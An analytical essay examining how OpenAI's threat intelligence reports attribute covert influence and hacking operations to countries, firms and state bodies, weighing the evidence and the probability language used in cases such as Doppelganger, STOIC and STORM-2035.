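# How OpenAI's threat intelligence team attributes influence and cyber operations

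## The reports and how they say who was responsible

OpenAI bans accounts that people use for hacking, scams and propaganda, and since February 2024 it has published reports on some of those bans. Many of the cases are covert influence operations. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes these as attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding the identity or intentions of the people behind them. OpenAI calls the people behind a case the "threat actor", whether or not it knows who they are. Most cases also carry an attribution, a judgement about the actor's identity. OpenAI may name only a country of origin, meaning the place from which somebody appears to run the operation, or it may also name a company or a state. A country of origin does not by itself show that the country's government ordered the operation.

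### The series and the team

OpenAI's first publication, produced jointly with Microsoft in February 2024, covered state-affiliated hackers. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) followed in May and covers five influence operations. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published in October, adds hacking groups and spam. OpenAI published three reports in 2025: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) in February, and two titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) in June and October. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, by its own count. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) followed in February 2026. Because the titles are so similar, dates are a safer way to tell the reports apart.

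OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team produces the reports. Ben Nimmo was its principal investigator in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024). He joined in February 2024, according to The Washington Post's *This threat hunter chases U.S. foes exploiting AI to sway the election* (2024). He was the sole author of the May report, and by June 2025 the author list had grown to five.

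Nimmo had previously studied influence operations at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), at the network-analysis company Graphika and at Meta. Those jobs influenced OpenAI's method. The layout of the case studies comes from Graphika, and the May 2024 report sorts its indicators (technical traces, such as web domains, that others can use to find the same activity) by a list of operational stages that Meta also uses. OpenAI also cites all three organisations. The field is small, and its members have often worked together.

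### How a case study is built

A typical case opens with a one-line description of the actor and the activity. A section headed "Actor" then states which accounts OpenAI banned and what the company concludes about the people using them. "Behavior" covers what those people asked the model for and which websites or social media accounts published the results. "Content" covers the themes and languages, and a final section assesses impact. The first three headings are those of Graphika's 2019 ABC framework.

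In October 2024 OpenAI replaced "content" with "completions", the technical word for what a model produces in answer to a prompt. The new heading points at a different kind of evidence. Anyone can collect the content that an operation posts in public, whereas only OpenAI holds the record of what its models produced for a given account. (The change was not quite thorough. One case in the same report still has a section headed "Content".)

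The October 2024 report also states at the top of most cases whether OpenAI found the operation through an internal investigation, after a tip from "a credible source", or after public reporting. Later reports leave this out of the opening line and mention the original lead only in some cases. The change is unfortunate because the lead often determines how much of the attribution is OpenAI's own.

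### The four links in an attribution

A full attribution in these reports needs four separate links, though OpenAI does not set out its reasoning as a chain. Outsiders can check some of these links much more easily than others.

| What has to be linked | Evidence the reports mention | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to one another | Shared infrastructure, related tasks, common working patterns | No |
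| Accounts to material found online | Generated text that matches posts, articles or profiles | In part: the posts are public, the generated text is not |
| Accounts to a country | Language of the prompts, hours of activity, undisclosed technical data | Rarely |
| Operators to an organisation or government | Users' statements about their work, business documents, earlier findings by others | Only where that evidence is public |

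A case from Ghana's 2024 presidential election shows the limits of public evidence. OpenAI found an operation that used ChatGPT to write comments in batches of thirty, all praising one candidate's policies, and posted each batch from a single account. Instagram users could have seen thirty admiring replies under one post and become suspicious, but only OpenAI could see that a ChatGPT user had requested exactly thirty.

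The link to a country is usually the hardest part of an attribution to check. Often OpenAI offers only evidence such as prompts written in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours, which readers can't verify. One exception is a February 2026 finding that an operation had people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI supported it with information that Facebook displays about the countries from which people manage some of its Pages.

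OpenAI has a fair reason to hold some of this back, since operators read the reports. Meta pointed out in 2022 that one Chinese network posted during the Chinese working day. When OpenAI caught the same network in 2025, the network's operators were asking ChatGPT for the best times to reach an American audience, which OpenAI thought might be a response to Meta's disclosure.

### From no origin to a named company

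The wording of an attribution depends on how many of these links OpenAI is prepared to assert. In the least specific attributions, it names no origin. One example is "Corrupt Comment", a small cluster of activity described in the OpenAI report of October 2024. The operator used OpenAI's programming interface, or API, to write English-language attacks on the Anti-Corruption Foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Fake accounts on X posted them as replies to the foundation's senior figures. OpenAI does not suggest who was behind the activity and calls the operator only an "unreported threat actor".

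At the next level of specificity, OpenAI identifies the actor's language. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes how the actor behind "ScopeCreep" hid Windows malware in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, an aiming aid for video games. This person or group signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI linked the accounts but described the actor only as "Russian-speaking", which fits people in many countries.

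OpenAI gave its clearest explanation of such restraint in October 2025. It had banned accounts whose operators wrote in Korean, worked hours that fitted the time zones UTC+8 and UTC+9, and overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI wrote that this evidence was consistent with North Korean hackers, but that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". The caution is sensible because South Korea shares North Korea's language and time zone. OpenAI seems to have been less cautious in a June 2025 case, "VAGue Focus", where Chinese prompts and mainland business hours are the main published grounds for "likely China-origin". It may well have had better evidence in the Chinese case, but the published text does not show whether it did.

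Some attributions name only a country. "A2Z" was a network of roughly 150 identified accounts on X and Facebook that posted in eleven languages, most prominently to praise Azerbaijan's government. The opening line of OpenAI's October 2024 report calls the network "US-origin", even though its content would suggest Azerbaijan, which is a useful warning against inferring an operator from a message. The report doesn't explain the US label, and suggests only that the range of topics might point to a commercial business. The web version, *Operation "A2Z"* (2024), omits the opening line and gives no country of origin. A year later OpenAI connected A2Z to an operation that its competitor Anthropic had exposed, but still didn't say who the actor was.

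Some attributions go further than a country and name a company. The Ghanaian comments belonged to an operation built around a website called "Empowering Ghana", which posed as a youth initiative and supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia against former President John Mahama. OpenAI wrote that the activity "was linked to" DigitSol, a commercial entity with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates, but did not say what the link was.

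The June 2025 report gives slightly more detail about "High Five", a Philippine operation that produced thousands of short comments, most of them praising President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos or attacking Vice-President Sara Duterte. OpenAI "connected" it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company. The same user had asked ChatGPT to analyse political posts, write the comments, and then draft sales pitches describing the campaign and its five TikTok channels. Some of the other output was ordinary commercial marketing. This is decent evidence that a public relations firm was involved, but it does not explain why OpenAI identified the firm as Comm&Sense. OpenAI refers to the firm's customer only as a "presumed current client".

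In May 2024, OpenAI used an even stronger verb for a third company, the Israeli firm STOIC, which it said "operated" the network. OpenAI does not explain how "linked to", "connected to" and "operated by" differ. It does not qualify any of the three attributions with "likely", although being named could damage a private company's reputation and lose it customers. The reports include no reply from DigitSol, Comm&Sense or STOIC, and no indication of whether OpenAI asked for one.

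### Whether OpenAI names state bodies itself

The highest level of attribution names a state body as responsible. For most of the series, OpenAI does this only by citing others. In May 2024 it associated some accounts with the Chinese operation Spamouflage, and credited Meta with linking that operation to Chinese law enforcement and the FBI with linking part of it to the Ministry of Public Security. In October 2024 OpenAI wrote that public reporting had affiliated the hacking group CyberAv3ngers with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and it cited a "credible source" for the assessment that the ChatGPT accounts appeared to belong to the group. The February 2025 report on Peer Review, a Chinese surveillance project, repeats the operators' claims that they were supplying information to Chinese security services, without endorsing those claims.

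In June 2025 a user stated in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI reported the claim and added that it had no independent evidence for it. In the same report, OpenAI was less careful about two Chinese hacking groups. It first describes them as actors that others have "publicly attributed" to the People's Republic of China (PRC), but two pages later calls them simply "PRC-affiliated".

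In its October 2025 report, OpenAI comes closer to making a finding of its own. It describes several users as "apparently linked" to Chinese government entities, and one, who wanted a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs' travel, as "likely connected to a government entity". It does not name the entities or give its evidence for the connections. It also says the pattern looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than adoption by an institution.

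In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned an account "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user had been asking ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". One status report described a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi and quoted its hashtag. Investigators then found a small number of posts with that hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, beginning in late October 2025, around the time the user asked ChatGPT to polish that report. From this and similar matches, OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement is running a large programme to silence critics at home and abroad.

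This is a stronger case than the Propaganda Department claim, because the user knew details that turned out to be true. The matches link the status reports to real activity online, but they do not independently establish who employed the user. The published evidence for that is mostly what the user typed. OpenAI names no ministry, bureau or even province, and it describes the individual in almost the same words Meta used for Spamouflage in 2023. So OpenAI has attributed activity to a branch of a state on its own evidence, but in the cases above, every identification of a specific organ, such as a ministry or the Revolutionary Guard, comes from others or from a user's unverified claim.

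### What "likely" means

American intelligence agencies face the same problem of wording and have a written rule for it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, obliges analysts who express a probability to choose from fixed terms:

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
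| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes confidence from likelihood. Likelihood is how probable something is, such as the operators being in China, while confidence depends on the basis for that judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst could think a Chinese origin likely but have low confidence in that view because it rests only on language and office hours. To keep the two distinct, ODNI forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

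The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of how analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

The directive does not bind a private company, and OpenAI's reports contain no equivalent. They define a covert influence operation and repeatedly explain the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses to rate an operation's reach, but they never define "likely", even though OpenAI seems to use degrees of it. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that parts of one operation "very likely" originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, while further activity "likely" came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. Readers cannot tell how much more confident OpenAI was about the first group.

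OpenAI's June 2025 report says that four of its ten cases "likely had a Chinese origin". If "likely" had the meaning US intelligence agencies give it, one or two of those four attributions would be wrong on average. OpenAI probably means something firmer, but the same passage also says that these cases "appeared to originate" in China, and the opening line of one of them says "China-origin" with no qualifier. Other common phrases, such as "linked to", "associated with" and "consistent with", assert an unspecified relation and give no probability.

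ODNI also expects analysts to explain changes in their judgements. OpenAI's reports on an operation known as STORM-2035 show why this is useful. In October 2024 OpenAI called it "a covert Iranian influence operation". In June 2025, after catching the operators again and seeing them write prompts in Persian, OpenAI called it "likely Iran-linked". The wording became weaker even though OpenAI had published more evidence, and it did not say in the later report whether its judgement had changed.

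## Operations that others had already identified

Much of OpenAI's attribution work consists of linking accounts to operations that others have already identified. Of the five influence operations in its May 2024 report, researchers had already described four. Only a Russian network that spammed comments on Telegram was wholly new. When an operation is already known, OpenAI mainly has to show that a ChatGPT account belongs to it. OpenAI then inherits the earlier attribution to a country, and sometimes to a specific state body, including any mistakes in it.

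### Matching text to known websites

The clearest example is Doppelganger, a Russian operation that posts anti-Ukraine material for European and American readers. The research group EU DisinfoLab, Meta and Microsoft had described it before OpenAI banned four clusters of accounts that it linked to "people acting on behalf of" the operation. One cluster translated Russian articles into English and French, many of which then appeared on rrn[.]media, a site that researchers have repeatedly attributed to Doppelganger. (The brackets prevent accidental clicks.) Another wrote and corrected French articles for franceeteu[.]today. A German-language cluster turned material from grenzezank[.]com into short posts for a Facebook group and page of the same name. The fourth wrote comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG. On X, throwaway accounts posted the comments beside links such as solarpanelfor[.]sale,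 which redirected readers to Doppelganger's sites.

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. A ChatGPT user whose fresh translations appear on rrn[.]media very probably works with the people who run it, because outsiders can't normally publish there. Copying text from a public site, as the German cluster did, or linking to one is weaker evidence, because anyone can do it. The disguised links are stronger evidence than ordinary ones, because someone who merely admired Doppelganger's articles would have little reason to hide them behind an address about solar panels.

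OpenAI also had some evidence of a Russian connection that did not depend on the Doppelganger name. The cluster that wrote for X and 9GAG reached OpenAI's models through a service that helped people in Russia get around the company's country restrictions. OpenAI linked the operation to Russia but did not name a company or agency behind it.

The order of events helps link ChatGPT users to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian entity that Reuters exposed in 2018. The users typically generated or proofread articles the day before they appeared on IUVM's site, iuvmpress[.]co, and generated the website tags immediately before publication. Someone who was only pasting IUVM's published articles into ChatGPT would have done so afterwards. One article also went online with a message from OpenAI's model among its tags. Any visitor to the site could have seen that message, but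 only OpenAI could see when the users worked on the articles.

### What the name Spamouflage carries with it

OpenAI published weaker evidence for linking accounts to Spamouflage. Users debugged code for revealscum[.]com, a site that published personal information about Chinese dissidents and called them traitors, but researchers had not seen this domain before, so it could not link the users to the older operation. They also wrote attacks on the dissident Cai Xia and articles about wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, a theme that OpenAI itself describes as common to Chinese influence operations in general. OpenAI presumably had better evidence in its account data, but the evidence it published consists mostly of familiar subjects and a familiar style.

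People disagree about what the name Spamouflage refers to. Global Affairs Canada's *Probable PRC "Spamouflage" campaign targets dozens of Canadian Members of Parliament* advises readers to treat it as "a tactic or technique, not an entity". If that is right, a resemblance to Spamouflage shows that somebody used the technique, but not that the same people were involved. Yet RRM Canada, the same ministry's unit for monitoring foreign disinformation, concluded that an operation against Canadian politicians was "likely Spamouflage, suggesting MPS involvement", referring to China's Ministry of Public Security. The FBI had attributed only some of Spamouflage's social media activity to an MPS unit, so the name alone is weak evidence that the MPS was involved in a new operation.

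OpenAI relied on Meta and the FBI for the link between Spamouflage and Chinese police, but added two hints of its own. A small cluster had generated praise in Chinese for a visit to Uzbekistan by the Minister of Public Security, an unusual subject for Spamouflage, and one operator had used ChatGPT for what looked like a test assignment for Communist Party members. Both would fit a police operation, but they are weak evidence of one, because the Party has roughly 100 million members and many people in China have reasons to flatter a minister. By February 2025 OpenAI had become more cautious about using the name Spamouflage, and did not apply it to another user who attacked Cai Xia because that user's other work did not fit the operation.

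### STOIC and the missing client

Outside researchers found the STOIC network before anyone had publicly named its operator. In March 2024, DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* described fake accounts that promoted a supposed Canadian non-profit, United Citizens for Canada. DFRLab counted at least fifty accounts on Facebook, eighteen on Instagram and more than a hundred on X. The accounts used AI-generated faces and posted identical or similar replies. OpenAI later found that some of this material came from ChatGPT accounts in Israel. It nicknamed the operation "Zero Zeno" and published four of its domains, including United Citizens for Canada's.

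OpenAI and Meta both named STOIC in the last week of May. CKOM, a Canadian broadcaster, quoted Meta as having "found links to STOIC", which Meta then banned. That wording is weaker than OpenAI's "operated". OpenAI's report credits DFRLab with earlier research on the network but does not credit Meta with the link to STOIC, so OpenAI seems to be presenting that link as its own finding. That is plausible because each company held account data that the other lacked. OpenAI does not say whether the two companies shared their findings before publishing. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) credits both companies with the attribution.

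Neither OpenAI nor DFRLab had said who was paying for the campaign. On 5 June the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned it, allocated about $2 million to it and hired STOIC to carry it out. According to the reprint on Portside, the report was based on documents and four current and former members of the ministry. The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers* quotes the ministry calling the claims "baseless". OPB's *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (2024) reports that the minister, Amichai Chikli, also denied them.

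The Times's account, based on four insiders and a set of documents, is better supported than the flat denial. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz also reported that the government had paid for the work, but it published on the same day as the Times and the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter, so the three may have shared material. Canada's foreign ministry was more cautious about the part of the campaign aimed at Canadians. It told the Toronto Star that it had corroborated "elements" of the allegations but could not "decisively attribute" the campaign to a state (*Feds raise concern over 'Islamophobic' campaign*).

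OpenAI called STOIC a "for-hire" actor and named no client. That was reasonable if it had only account data, since a contractor's prompts may contain nothing about who ordered the work. The Times identified the client through officials and documents, sources an AI company does not normally have.

The Times report also doesn't establish that the ministry was behind everything OpenAI found. It concerned a campaign to influence American lawmakers and the American public over the war in Gaza. STOIC's accounts also praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, and attacked India's ruling party during an election. Some accounts switched topics from Canada to India or the Histadrut within weeks. A firm with several clients could easily reuse its fake accounts this way, so a shared account is evidence that the same contractor ran two campaigns, but only weak evidence that the same client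 paid for both.

### STORM-2035: three companies and one Instagram profile

In August 2024 three companies each supplied a different part of the account of an Iranian operation. The first was Microsoft, whose *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), published on 9 August, described four websites that posed as American news outlets, some for the left and some for the right. Microsoft called the network behind them Storm-2035. It named three of the sites (EvenPolitics, Nio Thinker and Savannah Time) and placed them in a broader campaign of more than a dozen sites that had been running since at least 2020. Microsoft did not explain why it called the network Iranian, though it cited earlier work on EvenPolitics by the security company Mandiant. It also named no state body behind Storm-2035, although in the same report it tied several Iranian hacking groups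 to the Revolutionary Guard.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) followed a week later. OpenAI had used Microsoft's information to find ChatGPT accounts that were writing articles for five websites, including all three that Microsoft had named. The accounts were also writing short comments, which OpenAI traced to a dozen profiles on X and one on Instagram. Microsoft had not reported these profiles. Only a company that could see the drafts was well placed to notice that the same operation was writing both the articles and the comments.

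OpenAI passed its findings on to other companies, and Meta recognised the Instagram profile. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that Meta had deactivated the profile and that it was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland (*OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation*, 2024). This fitted what OpenAI had seen, since the profile posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. Before then, nobody had publicly connected the Scottish campaign with the websites Microsoft had identified.

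OpenAI's October 2024 report is inconsistent about when Meta caught the earlier network. The introduction dates the campaign to 2021, but the case study says Meta disrupted it in December 2022. The web version, *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), repeats the later date. Meta's own account, *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022), confirms that 2021 is correct. Meta removed eight Facebook accounts and 126 Instagram accounts that December and published the details in January 2022, which may explain the error. The error does not weaken the attribution.

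Part of the Iranian attribution relies on Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), which traces the network to people in Iran, including some with a background in teaching English as a foreign language. The report does not explain how Meta made the connection, and it names no organisation or government agency.

The teachers came up again in February 2025, after OpenAI had banned five more accounts used to write for Iranian operations. Some of these accounts were used mostly to design materials for teaching English and Spanish. Language teachers are common, and OpenAI's investigators knew what Meta had found, but the lesson plans were new evidence and matched an odd detail that Meta had published three years earlier.

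One of those five accounts was used for two operations that researchers had treated as separate. It generated French texts for critiquepolitique[.]com, which others had linked to STORM-2035, and English articles for IUVM's iuvmpress[.]co. OpenAI suggested that one operator might be working for both networks, but was right not to treat them as one operation, since a freelance writer could have two employers. The published texts also matched ChatGPT's output less closely than in the earlier cases. The operator appeared to have reworded material before publishing it, and OpenAI relied on its own models to judge that a published text was "highly likely" a rewrite of text from ChatGPT.

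This finding also relied on outside research. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024), a Washington think tank, had identified 19 websites as parts of one Iranian operation, starting from the sites that Microsoft and OpenAI had exposed. OpenAI then cited FDD's work when it matched new accounts to some of the wider network's sites. Although FDD had started partly from OpenAI's own findings, it documented the technical indicators that connected the sites, so other researchers could check the connections themselves. Such indicators can show that websites belong together, but showing that they are Iranian also requires separate evidence about at least one of them.

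When STORM-2035 returned in June 2025, OpenAI found its comments only on X and had no websites to match to the earlier operation. The operators had apparently tried to keep different kinds of work separate there. The published evidence for using the old name was therefore weaker, which may partly explain why OpenAI's wording about Iran became more cautious.

### Hacking groups and unnamed sources

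In the hacking cases OpenAI relies on others even more, and often does not say who they are.

| Group | How OpenAI words the connection | What the name rests on |
|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter (China) | "likely belonged to" | An unnamed "credible source" |
| CyberAv3ngers (Iran) | "appear to belong to" | An unnamed "credible source" |
| STORM-0817 (Iran) | "attributable to" | An unnamed "credible source" |
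| Velvet Chollima (North Korea) | "consistent with" | A partner's tip and similar methods |
| Stardust Chollima (North Korea) | "potentially related to" | A partner's tip and a "credible source" |
| Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda (China) | "used infrastructure related to" | Shared infrastructure |

OpenAI contributed its own evidence on SweetSpecter. In May 2024, a source warned the company that the group was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind those emails and found ChatGPT accounts that were also using it. OpenAI could therefore connect the accounts to the attackers itself, but it relied on the source to identify the attackers as SweetSpecter.

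In February 2025, OpenAI connected some accounts to Stardust Chollima only indirectly, describing them as potentially related to an actor that a credible source had assessed to be linked to the group. Either connection could be wrong, and OpenAI does not indicate how likely each is to be correct.

Similar methods alone are weak evidence of who is behind an operation. OpenAI twice reported on people who used ChatGPT to obtain remote IT jobs under false identities, a scheme that others have traced to North Korea. Both times it said it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. Some users in the June 2025 case may have been contractors in Africa. People of any nationality can profit from employment fraud, and public reports explain the North Korean technique well enough for others to copy it.

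Shared infrastructure, as in the Keyhole and Vixen Panda case, is harder to imitate. But hackers can rent servers or borrow them from one another, and the phrase "related to" leaves unclear how close the connection was.

Sources can have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a security company protecting a client or a government agency protecting its methods. But readers then have to trust both OpenAI and a source they cannot identify.

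### When agreement counts as confirmation

If Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all call an operation Iranian, two of them may be repeating the third's conclusion. To judge whether the attributions are independent, a reader needs to know what evidence each company had before it heard from the others, and whether that evidence was about who the operators were or only about which accounts belonged together.

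STORM-2035 does fairly well on this test. Meta had linked the Scottish network to people in Iran more than two years before OpenAI sent it the Instagram profile, so it cannot have based that judgement on Microsoft's 2024 report. The match could also have failed, since Meta might have found nothing or found a link to some other country.

Even here, the two companies' findings are not fully independent. Meta did not publish its reasons for tying the profile to the old network. Gulf News' *Facebook parent Meta removes network of fake accounts linked to Iran* reports that Ben Nimmo briefed the press on Meta's removal of that network. He later moved to OpenAI. The two companies still had different data, but if Nimmo or his colleagues had misjudged the Scottish network in 2021, they would probably not have been the first to notice the mistake in 2024.

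In other exchanges, it is harder to tell where a conclusion originated. In the February 2025 report, OpenAI described banning accounts that ran a romance scam and appeared to be in Cambodia. It had shared its findings with Meta, which investigated and reported that the activity seemed to come from a newly established scam compound there. Meta's investigation may well have produced new evidence of the location, but it may also have started from OpenAI's view that the scammers were in Cambodia. OpenAI's account does not show which company reached that conclusion first.

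Tips create a similar difficulty, even when OpenAI discloses them, because they can influence what investigators expect to find as well as where they look. OpenAI found "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation that posted on both sides of American political arguments, through a lead from Meta, which had first reported on the same actor in 2022. It found a Russian operation that it called "Stop News" through indicators in one of Meta's public reports. In the "Stop News" case, OpenAI did acknowledge that it could not verify whether the operation had posted some of its comments on Facebook and Instagram, because Meta had already removed the accounts.

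OpenAI's May 2024 report hardly confirms Spamouflage's link to the Chinese police, because it cited Meta and the FBI and added little of its own. Meta's finding may not be wholly separate from the FBI's either, since it appeared several months after the FBI's complaint of April 2023. Listing the FBI, Meta and OpenAI as three authorities for the police link would therefore overstate the evidence.

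Anonymous sources make such double counting almost impossible to detect. In the SweetSpecter case, OpenAI cited public research on the group by the security company Proofpoint and thanked Proofpoint for an image of one of the malicious emails. It did not say whether Proofpoint was also the "credible source". If it was, Proofpoint's research and OpenAI's attribution are largely the same judgement, and a reader would learn very little by checking one against the other.

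Microsoft's August 2024 report lists Iranian groups, with a column for Microsoft's own assessment of whom each group works for. For Storm-1660, Microsoft entered "Unknown" and noted separately that Meta attributes the group to an Iranian IT company. Readers can therefore see that the only attribution is Meta's.

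## Attributions that rest on OpenAI's own data

When nobody has described an operation before, OpenAI has no earlier attribution to match the accounts to, so it has to work out who the users are from what they typed, when they typed it and the technical data their accounts left behind. Only OpenAI can see the deciding evidence in these cases, and the amount it publishes varies considerably between them.

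### Bad Grammar

The Telegram network in the May 2024 report was new to researchers, and OpenAI named it "Bad Grammar" after its clumsy English. The operators used OpenAI's models to debug code that seemed designed to post on Telegram automatically. They then used the models to write replies to specific posts, and at least a dozen Telegram accounts appear to have published those replies. The replies accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and argued that the United States should stop supporting Ukraine. After the terrorist attack in Moscow in March 2024 and the detention of four Tajik nationals, a new set of accounts began calling for unity between Tajiks and Russians.

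OpenAI published screenshots of Telegram comments that matched its models' output, and wrote that the same accounts had repeatedly posted matching text. Such a pattern is hard to explain unless the ChatGPT users controlled the Telegram accounts or supplied their comments, although a single match might be a coincidence or a copied text. The operators also mistakenly posted some of the model's refusal messages, which any reader of the channel could have recognised as chatbot output.

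The evidence for Russia is much thinner. OpenAI wrote that it "linked this activity to individuals from Russia" but gave no evidence of where they were. The claim is also a little unclear, because "from Russia" could include emigrants, while the report's introduction refers to "operators in Russia". Outsiders have only the content to go on, and Russian speakers in Ukraine, Moldova or the Baltic states, some of whom share these opinions, could have written it. The Tajik comments are a somewhat better clue because they concern Russia's domestic politics, but a contractor abroad could have written them too. OpenAI is probably right about Russia, but readers can't confirm this from what it published.

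### Peer Review

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) includes more detail about the users but even less evidence that outsiders can check. The users wrote prompts in Chinese during mainland Chinese business hours and appeared to type them by hand. OpenAI concluded from "behavioral patterns and other findings" that they likely originated in China. The report doesn't describe the other findings, which could be as strong as a payment record or as weak as a vague resemblance.

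The most serious claims concern a product the users called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They had ChatGPT write what looked like sales pitches for it. According to these pitches, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI wrote that it could not verify the descriptions.

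Sellers exaggerate, so a sales pitch is poor evidence of who a product's customers are. It is better evidence that someone was trying to build the product, and OpenAI had some other evidence of that. Someone used another account in the cluster to debug code for a tool of this kind, which most often used Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Users also translated screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights, which is the kind of material such a tool would collect. The tool therefore probably existed, at least in part, but the only evidence connecting it to the security services is its sellers' claim.

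Outsiders can check almost none of this account, and their only real lead is the product's name. OpenAI could not find the group's comments online, did not know whether or where the code was running, and published no company name or web domain.

### Sponsored Discontent

OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) gives outsiders far more to examine. The users again wrote in Chinese and kept mainland business hours. They generated short English attacks on the dissident Cai Xia, and X accounts posing as Americans and Indians then posted them. The same users asked ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them into long pieces about American homelessness, drug use and political violence. News sites often published these pieces on the day the users generated them.

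OpenAI listed nineteen of the articles by headline and outlet. Fourteen appeared in Peru, two each in Mexico and Ecuador, and one in Spain. Anyone can look them up and read the bylines. Almost all named the same individual, and some linked that person to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication Co, Ltd. One article was labelled "patrocinado", or sponsored. The users had also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation.

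The bylines alone do not show that Jilin Yousen ran the ChatGPT accounts, since whoever pays for an article can often choose the name on it. OpenAI does not quite claim that it did. Its case study reports only what the bylines contained, although the introduction to its February 2025 report describes Jilin Yousen as having "appeared linked to deceptive social media activity". A journalist in Lima could test the connection by asking the newspapers who paid them.

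Only OpenAI could see that the same users had written both the Spanish articles and the comments attacking Cai Xia, and this changed the attribution. OpenAI wrote that if the comments had been the only activity, it might have concluded that the users were likely linked to Spamouflage. The articles did not fit Spamouflage's known behaviour, so OpenAI gave the case a new name. This doesn't rule out a connection, because Spamouflage could have hired a publicity firm or taken up a new kind of work. But a researcher who saw only the posts on X would probably have attributed them to Spamouflage with too much confidence.

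### What language, hours and job descriptions can show

OpenAI relies on language and working hours partly because it does not allow access from China. Users there have to connect through VPNs, which disguise their location, so their internet addresses usually point to the wrong country.

A user's language narrows down the possible countries without identifying one. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia share mainland China's time zone and have many Chinese speakers, so an office in any of them could produce the same two signals. Simplified characters count against Taiwan, where people write in traditional ones, but not against Singapore or Malaysia. Language can also mislead. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader who was under arrest in Argentina, and most of its users wrote their prompts in Russian. OpenAI traced the operation partly to Uruguay and Armenia and placed none of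 its users in Russia.

Regular office hours suggest that the activity is a job rather than a hobby. They would be stronger evidence of a mainland office if the activity also stopped for mainland public holidays, but OpenAI does not publish that comparison. An operator could fake the hours, although doing so for months would be tedious. Faking the language of the prompts is easier, since a chatbot can translate them.

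Users' statements about themselves can be more specific, and so more misleading. One user in "Sneer Review", an operation separate from Peer Review, claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department. People often give chatbots false job titles to get better answers, but OpenAI also had a performance review that the operation's users had drafted with ChatGPT. It described how they set up the operation, which platforms they targeted and how they maintained their accounts. OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the review.

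That match is good evidence that the writer knew the operation from the inside, but it does not identify the writer's employer. Another document, an essay in the style of an official police document on how members of China's public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline, suggests a different employer. The police are a state body, whereas the Propaganda Department belongs to the Communist Party. The accounts may have had several users, a contractor may have worked for both institutions, or the job claim may have been false. OpenAI sensibly went no further than "likely China-origin".

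In most of these cases, it is hard to tell from language and working hours who the users work for. Police officers and employees of an advertising agency in the same city, for example, speak the same language and keep similar hours. To tell them apart, OpenAI needs documents or statements about who employs or pays them, and those usually come from the users themselves.

### The fake Russian troll

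In June 2024 an X account posted what looked like an error message from a bot. It contained a snippet of code, a notice that the user's credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o model had run out, and an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English. The post spread widely. According to The Daily Dot, many people took it as evidence of Russian interference, but others thought something was wrong with it.

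OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) pointed out that the code in the message was invalid and misnamed the model. These flaws gave doubters good reason to think the message was fake, but could not show whether the account had been using AI at all.

OpenAI's records showed that its models had not produced the error message but had produced earlier posts by the same X account. The user had mostly told the model to be argumentative, on subjects including motorcycles, fantasy games and whether the world is flat. The account had used AI to argue with strangers, but the Russian connection was invented.

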